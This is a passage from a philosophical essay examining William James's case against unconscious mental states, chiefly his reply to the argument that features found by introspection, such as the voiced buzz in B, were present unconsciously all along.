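# Whether introspection reveals everything in experience, and whether unconscious mental states explain what it finds

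## The question and the terms it needs

People sometimes find things in their own experience that they had not noticed before. A lifelong English speaker learns that the sound of B has a buzz from the larynx that P lacks, and when she listens for the buzz, she hears it. A man who thought he was enjoying a film realises an hour in that he is bored, and it seems to him that he has been bored for most of the hour. What was in their minds before they made these discoveries? On one view, the buzz and the boredom were already there unconsciously, and attention uncovered them. On another, something else was there, and the buzz as she now hears it is a new sensation. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the American psychologist William James took examples like the buzz and the boredom from writers who held that such things had been in the mind unconsciously, and he argued against them.

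The dispute is hard to follow, partly because "introspection", "aware" and "unconscious" each cover several different things.

### Introspection

James thought that the word "introspection" hardly needed a definition. He took it to mean looking into our own minds and reporting what we find there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010, revised 2024), nearly all philosophers now set at least three requirements. Introspection must produce judgements about mental states rather than the outside world, the states must be one's own, and they must be current or just past. A woman who learns that she is angry by seeing her face in a mirror has not introspected, since she could learn of anyone's anger that way. Nor can introspection alone tell her that she was thinking about Montaigne yesterday. Philosophers disagree about whether the judgement must also be direct,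 detect a state that existed before it, or take special effort. As a working definition, introspection is finding out about one's own current or just-past mental states by turning one's attention to them. An introspective report is a statement that someone makes on that basis.

Even this much causes difficulty for the opening cases. The man in the cinema can introspect that he is bored, but he cannot tell by introspection alone that he has been bored for an hour, because most of the hour is out of its reach. For that he needs memory, and probably some inference from how often he looked at his watch. The woman's case depends on whether she has detected something in her earlier sensation. If listening for the buzz gives her a new sensation, she has not, and the two sides disagree partly about whether she has learned anything about her earlier hearing.

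### Never wrong, never silent, nothing hidden

Descartes held that even a demon who deceived him about the whole external world could not make it false that he seemed to see, hear and be warmed. People can easily slide from that thought into any of three claims about the mind.

Infallibility is the claim that introspective judgements are never wrong. Necessarily, if a person judges by introspection that she is in pain, she is in pain. Self-intimation is the converse claim that, necessarily, if she is in pain, she judges that she is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* points out that either could hold without the other. Someone might have only true beliefs about her mind but no beliefs about large parts of it. Or she might notice every pain she has but sometimes believe she is in pain when she is not. Completeness is the claim that introspection can reach every feature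 of an experience. It is weaker than self-intimation in one way, because the person only has to be able to find the feature, and stronger in another, because it covers the throb of the pain and its vague edges as well as the fact that she is in pain.

A counterexample to infallibility must be a false judgement that someone made by introspecting. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a man who wrongly believes he is angry because a friend told him so does not count, because he relied on testimony. The philosopher Paul Churchland imagined a captured spy whose interrogators briefly press a hot iron to his back nineteen times, then use an ice cube the twentieth time. The spy expects pain so strongly that for a moment he believes he is in pain. If he is not, infallibility is false. A defender can answer that the expectation produced a real moment of pain, so the spy was wrong only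 about the iron. Many such examples allow a similar answer, which makes infallibility harder to refute by anecdote than one might expect.

The standard case against self-intimation is David Armstrong's long-distance truck driver, who "comes to" at night and realises that he has been driving for some time without being aware of it. He kept to the road, so he must have seen it, yet he formed no judgement that he was seeing it. The case works only if his seeing was conscious and he failed to register it at the time. But he may have registered it and then forgotten, or he may have had no conscious experience of the road at all. If he had none, the example doesn't count against someone who claims only that conscious states make themselves known.

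Completeness would fail if some feature of experience vanished whenever the person having it looked for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a disagreement about whether people constantly feel their feet in their shoes or feel only what they are attending to. Suppose there is a constant faint pressure. When a woman turns her attention to her feet to check, the pressure may feel quite different from how it felt a second ago. Anna Giustina, in *Introspective Acquaintance*, calls this the phenomenal modification problem and credits it to the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano. If attention always alters the faint background feel of the shoes, then introspecting the present moment will never reveal it. James offers a weaker case when he asks who could list all the ingredients of a feeling like anger. Probably nobody could, but that might be due to lack of practice.

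Completeness is also a claim about features of experience, so it does not require introspection to provide theories of experience. The essay *Cognitive Phenomenology* gives an example. I may be able to tell by introspection that it looks to me as if there is a computer in front of me, but be unable to tell whether the objects I see constitute the character of my seeing. The second question is about the underlying nature of the state.

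If anything, the discovery of the buzz supports completeness, since the listener did eventually find it. The discovery also bears on self-intimation, because if the buzz was part of her experience for thirty years, she had it all that time without judging that she did.

### Five ways of not being aware

An overtone is a higher tone that sounds together with the main pitch of a note and helps give the note its character. In James's example, a friend's voice has an overtone that helps the hearer recall the friend's name. Suppose a woman hears the friend speak in the next room, and his name comes to her at once, which it would not have done without the overtone. Asked about it later, she says sincerely that she was not aware of any overtone. There are five possibilities for what she means or for what actually happened.

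She may have felt the overtone without attending to it. It would then have been part of how the voice sounded to her while she listened to the words. The usual comparison is with a habitual noise, such as a clock in the room. James reports that Théodore Jouffroy and Sir William Hamilton took our indifference to such noises as proof that we can feel what we don't attend to. The indifference doesn't prove this, because a person who no longer notices the clock may have stopped feeling it.

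She may have felt the overtone stand out for an instant and then forgotten it, as people forget most dreams within a few minutes of waking. James relies heavily on this possibility. When others argue that skilled habits must involve unconscious perceptions, he replies that the perceptions may be conscious but so quick and inattentive that no memory of them remains. The reply is reasonable but suspiciously convenient, since nothing would remain to check it against.

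The woman may also have felt the overtone, attended to it and remembered it, but have no name for it. She might say "There's a sort of ring in his voice" without knowing that the ring is an overtone. In *Introspection Without Judgment*, Giustina distinguishes introspection that classifies an experience as one of a certain type from a more primitive kind that doesn't, and the woman may have managed only the primitive kind. James remarks that if having feelings were enough to make someone a psychologist, babies in the cradle would be psychologists, and infallible ones. He sees a very wide gap between having a feeling and naming it.

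Someone who believes in unconscious mental states would say instead that the woman had a sensation of the overtone, as truly mental as her sensation of the main pitch, and that it led her to the name, but that she did not experience it at all. In the strict sense, an unconscious mental state is a mental state that the person who has it does not experience, and plenty of people think such states are common. *Hume's internal bundle grows a few extra knots* (1996), an essay in Times Higher Education, treats it as ordinary that many of an awake person's thoughts and sensations are not themselves conscious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers count the detection of speech sounds as in some important sense mental, although no one can introspect it.

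In James's own account, the hearer has no sensation of the overtone, conscious or otherwise. The overtone strikes the ear and changes the activity in the auditory parts of the brain, and the changed activity brings up the name. The hearer might be unable to tell, even while the friend is speaking, whether the overtone is there. The brain activity has no mental side of its own, but it contributes to a conscious thought of her friend.

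Her report fits all five accounts, so it cannot decide between them by itself. An unconscious sensation and a bare brain process are especially hard to tell apart, because either would lead her to the name without giving her anything to describe. Separating them requires some mark of the mental other than being conscious, for instance that the state represents the overtone and plays the kind of role in recognition that a conscious sensation would play. James would reject such a mark, because he allowed that a brain process may perform much the same function as an idea but denied that this makes it an idea.

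James drew one complication from French work on hysterical patients. Pierre Janet whispered orders to a patient called Lucie while she was deep in conversation with someone else. Her hand obeyed, and even wrote answers, while the Lucie who was talking knew nothing about it. James concluded that in some people consciousness can split into parts that are unaware of each other. If so, a state might be conscious, but not for the person who answers the question. He left open how far anything like this happens in everyone, and highly suggestible patients are a poor basis for a view about ordinary listeners.

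### Mind-stuff and the feelings that it requires

The dispute over unconscious states drew on a larger theory, the mind-stuff theory, which holds that mental states are compounds of smaller mental states, as bodies are compounds of atoms. Part of its appeal came from evolution. If nothing in nature appears from nowhere, then consciousness cannot have done so either, and some philosophers proposed that each atom of the original nebula had a speck of feeling attached to it, and that the specks combined as the atoms did. Herbert Spencer used musical tones to argue that feelings are compounds. Taps at up to about sixteen a second sound like separate noises, while faster taps sound like a single continuous tone. He inferred that the feeling of the tone consists of many brief feelings, each something like a tiny shock, and he suggested that colours, tastes and smells might consist of the same units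 arranged differently.

But a tone feels smooth and single, not like a crowd of shocks. Anyone who thinks it is a crowd of shocks must therefore hold that the hearer has the shocks without feeling them as shocks. Likewise, the specks of feeling in the nebula presumably had no one to notice them. The mathematician William Kingdon Clifford, whose essay on the nature of things in themselves appeared in the journal *Mind* in 1878, accepted this consequence. In a notice that January, The Spectator reported that he maintained "roundly" that there can be feeling without consciousness. Just before that, in discussing a similar proposal about reflexes, it had asked whose feeling it could be if no one was aware of it.

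James thought that Spencer had put the fusion in the wrong place. A frog's muscle twitches at each electric shock when the shocks pass slowly through its nerve, but stays contracted when they come fast. The taps might merge in the same way on their path through the nervous system, so that one slow process in the cortex goes with one feeling of tone, and no little feelings ever existed. James admitted that no experiment had settled the matter, so this shows only that we need not accept Spencer's inference. His other objection is more serious, if it is sound. If twelve men stand close together and each thinks hard of one word of a twelve-word sentence, nobody is thinking the whole sentence. Similarly, a hundred feelings packed together are still a hundred feelings, and any feeling of the whole that arises is an additional one.

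That objection rests on James's principle that "the essence of feeling is to be felt". On this view, a feeling is exactly as its owner feels it, so one smooth feeling cannot really be a thousand rough ones. A defender of mind-stuff has to deny this, and the most promising way to do so was to argue that features found on reflection were in the mind unconsciously all along. The dispute continues in a later form in present-day philosophy of mind. Roelofs (2020) quotes a thesis called revelation, which says that conscious experience cannot turn out to be, in itself, quite different from how it appears in introspection.

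Revelation involves introspection, whereas James's principle concerns only what a feeling is. The principle leaves open whether the person who has the feeling will describe it correctly a moment later. James could therefore hold it and also conclude that introspection is "difficult and fallible", against Brentano and Friedrich Ueberweg, who claimed that the states we apprehend inwardly are just as they appear. The principle does rule out an unconscious sensation of the overtone. If the woman in the next room did not feel the overtone in any way, she had no sensation of it, and something else brought her friend's name to mind.

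## The argument that features found on reflection were there unconsciously

On reflection, people often seem to find something in a feeling that they did not feel at the time. This should be impossible if a feeling is exactly as its owner feels it, so believers in unconscious mental states argued that what people find was there unconsciously. This argument is the tenth of ten "proofs" of such states that James collected from various writers and answered in the *Principles*. He conceded that it was less obviously inadequate than the others, and he stated it on his opponents' behalf with many examples.

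### What people discover

The tenth proof begins with people who, like the bored man in the cinema, learn they have misjudged their own state. A woman realises she is in love with someone she thought she only liked. A man goes over his reasons for an act and finds jealousy and greed he had hardly suspected.

Most of the other examples are sensations. Many times an hour, people open and close the glottis (the gap between the vocal cords), tense their eardrums, shut off the passage from the nostrils to the throat, and focus their eyes on something near. Each of these supposedly has its own feeling, but few people could say which feeling it is. The heart, lungs, glands and muscles supposedly produce a stream of nameless feelings that together make up a person's sense of bodily life. Some psychologists also held that we judge distance, shape and size partly by "feelings of innervation" (feelings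 of the effort we put into moving our muscles) without noticing that we use them. Almost any sensation also seems different once we attend to it, and the difference can seem like something new. James's opponents insisted that whatever attention reveals must have been there already.

They could say the most about consonants. Older writers called B, D, G, V and Z "sonants" and P, T, K, F and S "surds"; modern writers call them voiced and voiceless. English speakers constantly tell the two groups apart, though few could say how. James attributes to his opponents the view that a sonant is just the matching surd with a sound from the larynx added. This oversimplifies the phonetics, but granting it for now makes the argument easier to follow.

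### Four premises

James wrote the proof as continuous prose. It can be set out as four premises:

1. Discovery: by attending to a sensation, a person finds an element in it that she had not noticed.
2. Discrimination: she was already using that element to tell the sensation from similar ones, so it was in her mind.
3. Unconsciousness: she had not singled the element out, so it was in her mind unconsciously.
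4. Identity: the element she notices later is the very same idea that was there before.

It follows that one idea can exist in the mind in two ways, consciously and unconsciously.

Suppose a woman who knows no phonetics hears someone say "bat" and then "pat". A teacher tells her to put her fingers on her throat, say the two consonants and listen. She hears a buzz in B but not in P. This gives us the premise of discovery, which seems safe enough because she can now describe something she could not have described yesterday.

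She has also told "bat" from "pat" since she was a small child. If B is P plus a buzz, only the buzz separates the two words, so her hearing must have depended on it. But the premise of discrimination also implies that the buzz was in her mind. In James's wording, "The elements must exist, for we use them to discriminate by." A vending machine tells coins apart by their weight, but nobody thinks it has a sensation of weight. To get from "her recognition depended on the buzz" to "she had a sensation of the buzz", we have to make the natural but unproven assumption that people can tell things apart only by means of something in their minds.

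Yesterday B seemed to her a single, simple sound, and she did not notice the buzz in it. According to the premise of unconsciousness, her sensation of the buzz was therefore unconscious. But not noticing something is different from not experiencing it. If people can experience a thing without attending to it, she may have consciously felt the buzz every time she heard a B, in which case her sensation of it was not unconscious.

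Finally, according to the premise of identity, the buzz she hears today is the same idea that helped her yesterday, but now conscious. She cannot check this, because she cannot put yesterday's sensation next to today's. She can confirm that the letter is the same and that her larynx does the same thing when she says it, but these are facts about the sound and her throat, not her sensations.

The opponents needed identity to infer what yesterday's state was like from what she hears today. Without it, someone could still accept the other three premises and hold that an unconscious state helped her tell the words apart, and that a new conscious sensation replaced it when she began to listen. He would believe in unconscious mental states, but he could not say that her simple-seeming B was really a buzz and something else together. The defender of mind-stuff wants to say that. Spencer's single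 smooth tone was supposed to be many little shocks, and B would be a familiar case of the same kind, a sensation with parts that its owner had not felt as parts. If there are such cases, a feeling need not be as its owner feels it, and James's main objection to mind-stuff fails.

### Love, jealousy and the glottis

The examples don't all fit this pattern. A man who finds that he has been in love for some weeks had not been using his love to tell things apart, as the woman told words apart. If anything, he failed to tell love from liking, whereas she was right every time about which word she had heard.

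The case of love lacks the premise of discrimination, so the argument needs another reason, and the obvious one is that the love explains what he did. He may have walked home by a longer road that passed her house, or remembered everything she said at dinner and nothing anyone else said. A jealous motive can be supported in the same way. If a man was much harsher about a rival's work than about equally bad work by a stranger, jealousy would explain it. These inferences are reasonable, but they are drawn from behaviour, and somebody else could draw them. There are also other possible explanations. He may have consciously felt something for her for weeks without calling it love, and that feeling might explain the longer walk just as well.

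Boredom is similar, except that memory may help a little. If the man in the cinema recalls looking at his watch, that is some evidence that he was bored earlier. But we can't tell from this whether the boredom was unconscious or was a conscious restlessness that he didn't name.

The glottis example supports the argument less well than either of the other two. Nobody claims to tell one thing from another by the feeling of the glottis closing, and the feeling seldom explains anything a person does. The claim that we have it many times an hour before we attend to it is simply part of how the example is described. Feelings of innervation are a better example in one respect. They were supposed to help us judge near from far, and if they did, the premise of discrimination would apply to them, though James doubted that such feelings existed.

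The variety of examples therefore makes the tenth proof look better supported than it is. The argument with all four premises applies only to sensations like B, and the other cases need separate arguments.

### Leibniz on the sea

The idea that we have sensations too slight to notice is much older than the theory of mind-stuff. The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz defended it early in the eighteenth century in a reply to John Locke, who denied that the mind is always thinking. Leibniz wrote in *New Essays on Human Understanding* (Jonathan Bennett's version, 2005) that at every moment we have infinitely many perceptions that we are not aware of, because they are too small and too many, or too unvarying. His example is someone who lives beside a mill and stops attending to its motion, though it still affects his ears and his soul.

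His favourite example was the roar of the sea. He argued that to hear the roar from the shore, we must hear the noise of each wave, although we would not notice any one of them by itself. If a single wave had no effect on us, a hundred thousand waves would have none either, because a hundred thousand nothings cannot make something. He compared a loud noise waking a sleeper to a force breaking a rope. Even the strongest force would never break the rope unless the smallest force stretched it slightly.

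James put the waves first among the ten proofs he listed and called the reasoning a fallacy of division, the mistake of taking what is true of a collection to be true of each member. If a pound weight tips a balance, it does not follow that an ounce tips it a sixteenth as far. An ounce may not move the balance at all, though it contributes something that helps the balance move when the other ounces are added. Likewise, each wave affects the nerve and helps to bring about the sensation, but that effect on the nerve is not yet a perception.

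This reply is right about the argument as people usually quote it, but Leibniz didn't rely only on the claim that nothings can't add up to something. He also held that body and soul are in harmony, so that something in the soul corresponds to everything that happens in the body. If that is true, a slight perception corresponds to the slight effect of one wave on the ear. The nerve-effect that James allowed is therefore enough to support Leibniz's conclusion only if body and soul are in harmony.

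Leibniz also appealed to the law of continuity, the principle that nature never makes leaps. Jorgensen (2009), in *The Principle of Continuity and Leibniz's Theory of Consciousness*, takes the law to cover conceptual connections as well as those of cause, space and time. Leibniz concluded from it that noticeable perceptions grow by degrees out of ones too small to notice. On James's view, there must be some point at which slightly more excitement of the nerve produces a sensation where there had been none, which looks like a leap. James was untroubled by such leaps, and elsewhere in the chapter he points out that if you blow harder and harder through a tube, the note gets louder until it suddenly gives way to the octave above. A follower of Leibniz could answer that the air in the tube changes gradually even if the note doesn't. But James's view requires only that a gradual change in a cause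 can produce a sudden change in its effect, as it does in the tube.

Another of Leibniz's examples is closer to the tenth proof. If somebody draws our attention to a noise just after it has stopped, we remember it and realise that we had some sense of it. Leibniz concluded that we were not aware of the noise while it lasted. The listener discovers something about her own past hearing, as the woman with the buzz seems to. But the listener's memory fits at least as well with the view that she heard the noise consciously but did not attend to it.

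### Hamilton's latent states and Mill's answer

Sir William Hamilton brought Leibniz's doctrine into British philosophy in lectures he first wrote in 1836. He thought the mind could hold things "latently" to three degrees. In the first, a person who knows Latin still knows it while he is thinking about his dinner, and nobody disputes this kind. The second is knowledge that appears only in abnormal states. Hamilton repeated a story about the Comtesse de Laval, whose servants heard her talking in her sleep in a language none of them knew. A nurse from Brittany recognised it as Breton, which the countess had spoken as a small child but could not understand a word of when awake. The story reached Hamilton through two other people, so we should be careful with it. Even if it is accurate, it shows only that she had retained some of the language, and a lasting change in her brain would explain that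 without unconscious ideas of Breton words.

His most ambitious claim was that ordinary mental life depends on latent activity. If the smallest spot a person can see is divided in two, she cannot see either half alone. He argued that each half must still modify her mind, since otherwise the two together would not, and that her smallest conscious sensation therefore has unconscious parts.

In 1865 John Stuart Mill attacked the doctrine that there could be unconscious states of mind in *Sir William Hamilton's Doctrine of Unconscious Mental Modifications*, a chapter of his book against Hamilton. James took from the chapter the remark that a certain quantity of a cause may be needed before it produces any of its effect. If so, each half of the spot can affect the eye and the nerve, and no sensation need occur until both halves act together. Hamilton gave no good reason for treating the mental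 effect as something that must shrink in step with its cause and never reach zero.

He based another argument on the way thoughts follow one another. Once, when he thought of Ben Lomond, a mountain in Scotland, he found himself thinking next of the Prussian system of education. He could see no connection until he remembered that he had met a German on the summit. He decided that thoughts of the German, then Germany, then Prussia must have linked the two without becoming conscious. He compared these thoughts to the middle balls in a row of billiard balls. When a ball strikes one end of the row, only the ball at the far end rolls away, and those between pass on the blow without moving.

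The Scottish philosopher Dugald Stewart had explained such gaps differently, holding that the missing ideas were conscious for an instant and then immediately forgotten. Hamilton objected that consciousness and memory vary together, so where there is no memory there can have been no consciousness. He added that we already had to accept unconscious modifications of the mind to explain perception, and should not bring in a second explanation when one would do. This appeal to economy fails if Mill was right about perception. The objection from memory matters more, because James relied on forgetting as heavily as Stewart did. But James could answer it with his report that a hypnotised man who is told during his trance that he will remember it may remember everything when he wakes, whereas without the suggestion he would have remembered nothing. If James's description is accurate, what a person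 can recall afterwards is a poor guide to how much he was conscious of.

### The first nine proofs

Hamilton's missing link reappears as the third proof on James's list. James answered the first nine proofs with different combinations of just three replies: forgotten consciousness, split-off consciousness, and a process in the nervous system without any idea.

| | The fact | What was supposed to be unconscious | Reply |
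|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | We hear the roar of many waves | A perception of each wave | Nerve process |
| 2 | We carry out skilled habits while thinking of something else | Perceptions, inferences and decisions | Forgotten or split-off consciousness |
| 3 | A thought of A leads to C, with no thought of the link B | The idea of B | Forgotten consciousness or brain process |
| 4 | We wake with a problem solved, or at an hour we chose the night before | Thinking and keeping time | Forgotten consciousness |
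| 5 | Patients in epileptic attacks eat a restaurant dinner and pay for it | Reasoning | Forgotten consciousness |
| 6 | Notes in simple ratios sound pleasant together | Counting the vibrations | Brain process |
| 7 | We draw good conclusions that we cannot justify | A mass of stored ideas | Brain process |
| 8 | Animals pursue ends that they do not foresee | Intelligence | Nervous process |
| 9 | A small image on the retina looks like a distant man, not a tiny one | Inference | Brain process |

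Some of these replies are much better than others. The one about musical notes is hard to fault, since a brain could respond agreeably to simple ratios without anyone counting anything. The analogy of hypnosis supports the fifth. The fourth is only a few words long but assumes a lot. It implies that a man who wakes punctually at five consciously kept track of the time for some part of the night and then forgot it, and James offers no evidence for this.

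James did not need to prove any of the alternatives to block the proofs, because his opponents claimed that only unconscious ideas could explain the facts. But he also preferred the alternatives, and his policy about what psychology should do gave him a reason to. In his preface, James says that psychology as a natural science can find out which thoughts go with which conditions of the brain, and that it becomes metaphysics when it explains thoughts by "deeper-lying entities". Unconscious ideas would be entities of that sort. Someone who does not share this policy has less reason to prefer a bare brain process to an unconscious idea.

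James referred readers to Eduard von Hartmann's *Philosophy of the Unconscious* and an 1880 book by Edmond Colsenet for the fullest statement of the case against him. Hartmann saw unconscious thought everywhere in the universe, and James considered his logic so lax that going through his arguments would be a waste of time. James noted that Wilhelm Wundt and Hermann von Helmholtz, who had done most to popularise unconscious inference in perception, had since retreated from it, and he suggested that Hartmann's excesses might have put them off. This is a guess about their motives, not an argument against the view. Because James skips Hartmann's arguments, a reader who has only the *Principles* can't judge whether he was right about Hartmann.

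### Why the old replies were not enough

James said that the tenth proof demanded "a new sort of reply" but did not fully explain why. We can see why by applying the earlier replies to the buzz.

Mill's point about quantity does not apply, because the buzz is loud enough for the woman to hear as soon as she listens for it. Forgetting is also an unlikely explanation. Before her lesson, she would have reported one simple sound even if we had asked her immediately after she said B aloud. She would have to have noticed the buzz and forgotten it every time she heard the letter, for years. If the explanation were split-off consciousness, a part of her mind would have been hearing the buzz separately, and the rest of her mind would have gained access to it as soon as a teacher mentioned it. Nothing else about her suggests that her mind is divided in this way.

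The brain process does better because it can explain how she told "bat" from "pat" without any sensation of the buzz, just as a brain's response to an overtone can bring a friend's name to mind. That removes the support for the premise of discrimination. But the woman actually finds the buzz, whereas the hearer in the overtone case may never find the overtone, and in the other eight proofs, too, a theorist supplies the unconscious item to explain a result. She can listen to the buzz for as long as she likes, and it seems to her to have been in the sound all along. The brain process does not explain what she has found if the buzz was not in her earlier sensation. It also does not address love or boredom, where no one had argued from discrimination.

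This left the premise of identity, which was not explicit in the other nine proofs. James accepted that people make these discoveries but denied that what they find is the earlier state itself, now conscious.

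## James's objection: two mental states mistaken for one

James called the reasoning of the tenth proof "one tissue of confusion". He charged that his opponents describe two mental states as a single idea, "published as it were in two editions". The two states may be about the same outside thing, as yesterday's and today's hearings of B are, or the later state may be about the earlier one, as when a man thinks over what he has been feeling for some weeks. In both cases the later state has features that the earlier one seems to lack, and the opponents explain this by claiming that the earlier state had them unconsciously. On James's view, finding a feature in the later state doesn't show that the earlier state had it, because they are two different states.

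James thought people could avoid the confusion by making two distinctions. The first is between a mental state and the thing it is about, which he used against the examples of sensations. The second is between having a mental state and knowing things about it, which he used against the examples of love and vague bodily feelings.

### A sensation and the thing it is a sensation of

The woman who learned to listen for the buzz heard the same letter yesterday and today, but James held that her two sensations of it differ enormously, more than the sensations of two voiceless consonants such as P and T. She got one by taking in the sound as a whole and the other by deliberately picking it apart, and he found it unbelievable that similar brain processes could produce both.

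This appeal to the brain is weak. In 1890 nobody could compare the two processes, and they might share a stage even if they differ greatly overall. The comparison with P and T also seems exaggerated, since she easily recognises today's sound as the B she has always heard. But James can give up both claims and still insist that the sound differs from her sensations of it.

In his chapter on the stream of thought, James blames language for the confusion. We name a thought after its object and then assume that the thought is built like the object. If the object has parts, we suppose that the thought of it consists of thoughts of those parts. By the same reasoning, a thought of something permanent would itself be permanent, but a thought of Mont Blanc does not last as long as the mountain. James also described a related mistake, the psychologist's fallacy, in which someone who studies a mental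 state reads his own knowledge of it into the state. For example, a teacher of phonetics knows that B includes a sound from the larynx, so she may assume that her pupil's sensation includes it too.

James found the same habit in his own students, who insisted that the taste of lemonade consists of the taste of lemon and the taste of sugar. He told them that although the drink contains lemon and sugar, its taste is a new one that resembles both of their tastes but contains neither. Many people would say that they can taste the sourness in lemonade, so he was probably too confident that it is absent. But he was right that we can't infer the parts of a taste from a list of ingredients.

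The glottis example has the same structure. A man who reads about the glottis may close it on purpose and discover the small catch in the throat that comes just before a cough. James's opponents recognize only the glottis and the feeling of its closing, which they say was unconscious until now. James adds a different feeling that the man used to have whenever his glottis closed. That old feeling came from the same part of his throat and made him in some way aware of it, but it was of a different kind from the present feeling, "the like of which he never had before". James doesn't explain how he knows that the old feeling existed, and he may have taken it over from his opponents. Elsewhere in the reply he allows that a brain process alone can stand in the place of the later idea. His objection works whether or not the old feeling existed, provided that whatever was there before was not the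 present feeling.

James found an ally in the German psychologist Theodor Lipps, whose 1883 book reached him only after he had written his own text. Lipps considers an object that someone sees in daylight and again at night. By day its colours are varied and strong and have sharp edges. At night they are duller, close to a common grey or brown, and run into each other. Lipps argues that the person has two perceptions, rather than one that is first clear and then dim. The night perception is not dim in itself, because its colours, like the daytime ones, are exactly what they are. The person knows, or believes, only that one real object corresponds to both perceptions and that the daytime perception represents it better. The person then puts the object in the place of the perceptions and talks as if one thing had been in his mind twice, once clearly and once obscurely.

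This example differs from the buzz because someone who sees a red cushion look grey at dusk usually can't tell that it is red, whereas the woman could always tell B from P. We can remove the difference by using two cushions, one red and one blue, that look equally bright by day. As the light fails, the eye becomes much less sensitive to red light than to blue, so the red cushion looks nearly black and the blue one pale grey. Someone who comes into the room can tell them apart only because one is red and the other blue, yet she has no sensation of either colour. In the same way, the buzz may make the whole of B sound different from the whole of P. The woman could then consciously tell the letters apart by how each one sounds, without having had any sensation of the buzz.

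So the premise of discrimination needn't be true. Whether hearing B is in fact like this is a separate question.

### Having a feeling and knowing about it

James writes that when he decides he has been in love for several weeks without knowing it, he is naming a state that he had not named before but that was fully conscious. The earlier feeling was towards the same person as his present, "much more inflamed" feeling, led continuously into it, and is similar enough to share its name. But they are two different feelings, and the earlier one consisted only of what he felt at the time.

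James can agree if his opponents protest that he really was in love all along. Suppose a woman has a dull ache on Tuesday and learns on Thursday that it comes from her appendix. It was appendicitis on Tuesday too, but nobody would conclude that she had an unconscious thought of her appendix then. Many things can be true of a feeling without being part of it, such as what caused it and what it turned into. "It was love" may be partly a claim about the feeling's causes or development, since people are often unwilling to call a feeling love until they have seen how it develops.

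James says much the same about the faint feelings from the heart, the lungs and the other organs. A person may learn very little from them about what his organs are doing, but they are not blurred copies of stronger feelings he might have had. Faintness is part of the feeling itself, and someone who later classifies the feeling and works out where it came from is having another thought about it.

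James develops the distinction more fully elsewhere in the *Principles*, where he separates "knowledge of acquaintance" from "knowledge-about". A man knows the colour blue when he sees it and the flavour of a pear when he tastes it, but he can't describe either to someone who has never experienced it, or say what makes it what it is. He is acquainted with them but knows hardly anything about them. The terms are relative, since the same thought may count as knowledge about a thing when compared with a simpler thought, and as mere acquaintance when compared with a fuller one. People can also move from knowledge-about to acquaintance by staring blankly at a thing, and back again by starting to notice and analyse it.

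Before her lesson, the woman was acquainted with B but knew little about it. She knows more now, but that is no reason to think she knew it unconsciously before. Similarly, a chemist may know which compounds give a pear its flavour, but he did not know this unconsciously when he ate pears as a boy.

Still, this distinction is not enough to show that her earlier and later sensations differed. Someone could hold that her sensation of B stayed the same and that she only gained some knowledge to go with it. To rule this out, James has to rely on his claim that analysing a sound changes how it sounds, or on a more general claim about all mental states.

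### No mental state comes back

James's general claim is that no mental state ever returns exactly as it was. He says we perceive the same object again, not the same sensation, when someone strikes a piano key equally hard twice or when we look again at the same grass, even though the sensations seem the same. The grass outside his window looks equally green to him in the sun and in the shade, but a painter would have to paint one part dark brown and another bright yellow. He also cites Helmholtz's calculation that white marble in a painting of a moonlit building, viewed in daylight, is ten to twenty thousand times brighter than real marble under the moon. We still see it as moonlit marble. We pay little attention to how much our sensations vary because we care about the objects.

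James also held that context changes what a person hears. When thunder breaks a silence, he says, a person hears thunder-breaking-upon-silence, which feels quite different from the same thunder following more thunder. If he is right, a B that the woman hears after a teacher has told her what to listen for might differ from all her earlier ones even if she found no buzz in it.

James also argued that the same feeling can't occur twice because the brain never returns to exactly the same state. He held that everything that has happened in the meantime leaves some trace in the brain, and that every change in the brain, however small, brings an equal change in feeling.

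If he is right, the premise of identity is false, and we don't need to discuss attention. Yesterday's B and today's would be different ideas even if the woman had never met the teacher. But this doesn't settle the dispute, because an opponent can accept that no two hearings are perfectly alike and still maintain that both had a buzz in them. The argument from the brain implies that something must have changed between the two days, but it doesn't identify what changed.

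It is also hard to reconcile with James's answer to Leibniz, where he allowed that a single wave may affect the nerve without producing any perception. Here he thinks that every change in the brain presumably has a mental result. He can hold both views if the wave slightly alters the whole of what the hearer feels without giving her a perception of the wave. But then her feelings would differ in ways she couldn't detect, and a follower of Leibniz might reply that this was most of what he wanted to show.

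### Does James assume what his opponents deny?

The opponents offered the tenth proof as a reason to give up the principle that a feeling is exactly as its owner feels it. In his reply, James insists that an idea can exist only in "a fully conscious condition". This is a version of the same principle, so he can't fairly use it against people who have just argued that it is false.

James doesn't need this principle to show that their argument fails. They have to establish that the buzz the woman hears today is the idea she had yesterday. Their evidence is that her sensations on the two days are of the same sound and help her do the same thing, but this could be true of two different sensations. Even someone with no opinion about whether ideas can be unconscious should accept this. James needs the principle only for his further claim that there was definitely no unconscious idea of the buzz.

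James also complains that his opponents "throw away the logical principle of identity" by letting a thing in the mind be all kinds of other things and still be itself. This seems unfair, because a leaf can turn from green to red and still be the same leaf, so perhaps one idea can be unconscious on Tuesday and conscious on Wednesday. But the leaf continues to exist while it changes. The woman spends hours between Tuesday and Wednesday without hearing a B, and for the same idea to return, it must have existed somewhere in the meantime. James thought that a permanent idea which appears in consciousness from time to time was "as mythological an entity as the Jack of Spades".

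His opponents would do better to say that she had two sensations, one on each day, each including a buzz of the same kind, than to defend an idea of that sort.

### How could he know what the earlier sensation was like?

James has more trouble with this revised claim. Listening for the buzz may change how B sounds, just as attending to one's shoes may change how they feel. If it does, the woman can't find out by listening what her old sensation was like. James can't find out this way either, yet he is certain that the man attending to his glottis has an absolutely new feeling.

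Memory is not much help, because the woman's memory that B used to seem simple could mean that it positively seemed to have no parts, or only that it never struck her as having any. If the question had not occurred to her, she would probably describe either experience in the same words. James himself notes "our inability to tell whether two sensations received apart are exactly alike". He was warning people who are sure that their sensations are the same, but the warning applies just as well to someone who is sure that they differ. He also compares trying to catch certain fleeting feelings by introspection to trying to turn up the gas fast enough to see how the darkness looks, and listening for the unanalysed B is much the same.

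James's best reply is that this ignorance weakens his opponents' position more than his. Their argument relies on the premise that the buzz was present earlier, so if nobody can tell whether it was, they have not made their case. He need only say that it may have been absent. This is a good reply, but it requires him to weaken "absolutely new" to "possibly new". To claim more, he would need evidence other than the woman's impression of her own past, such as evidence about what listeners can do with a sound before they analyse it.

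### Could the two sensations share a part?

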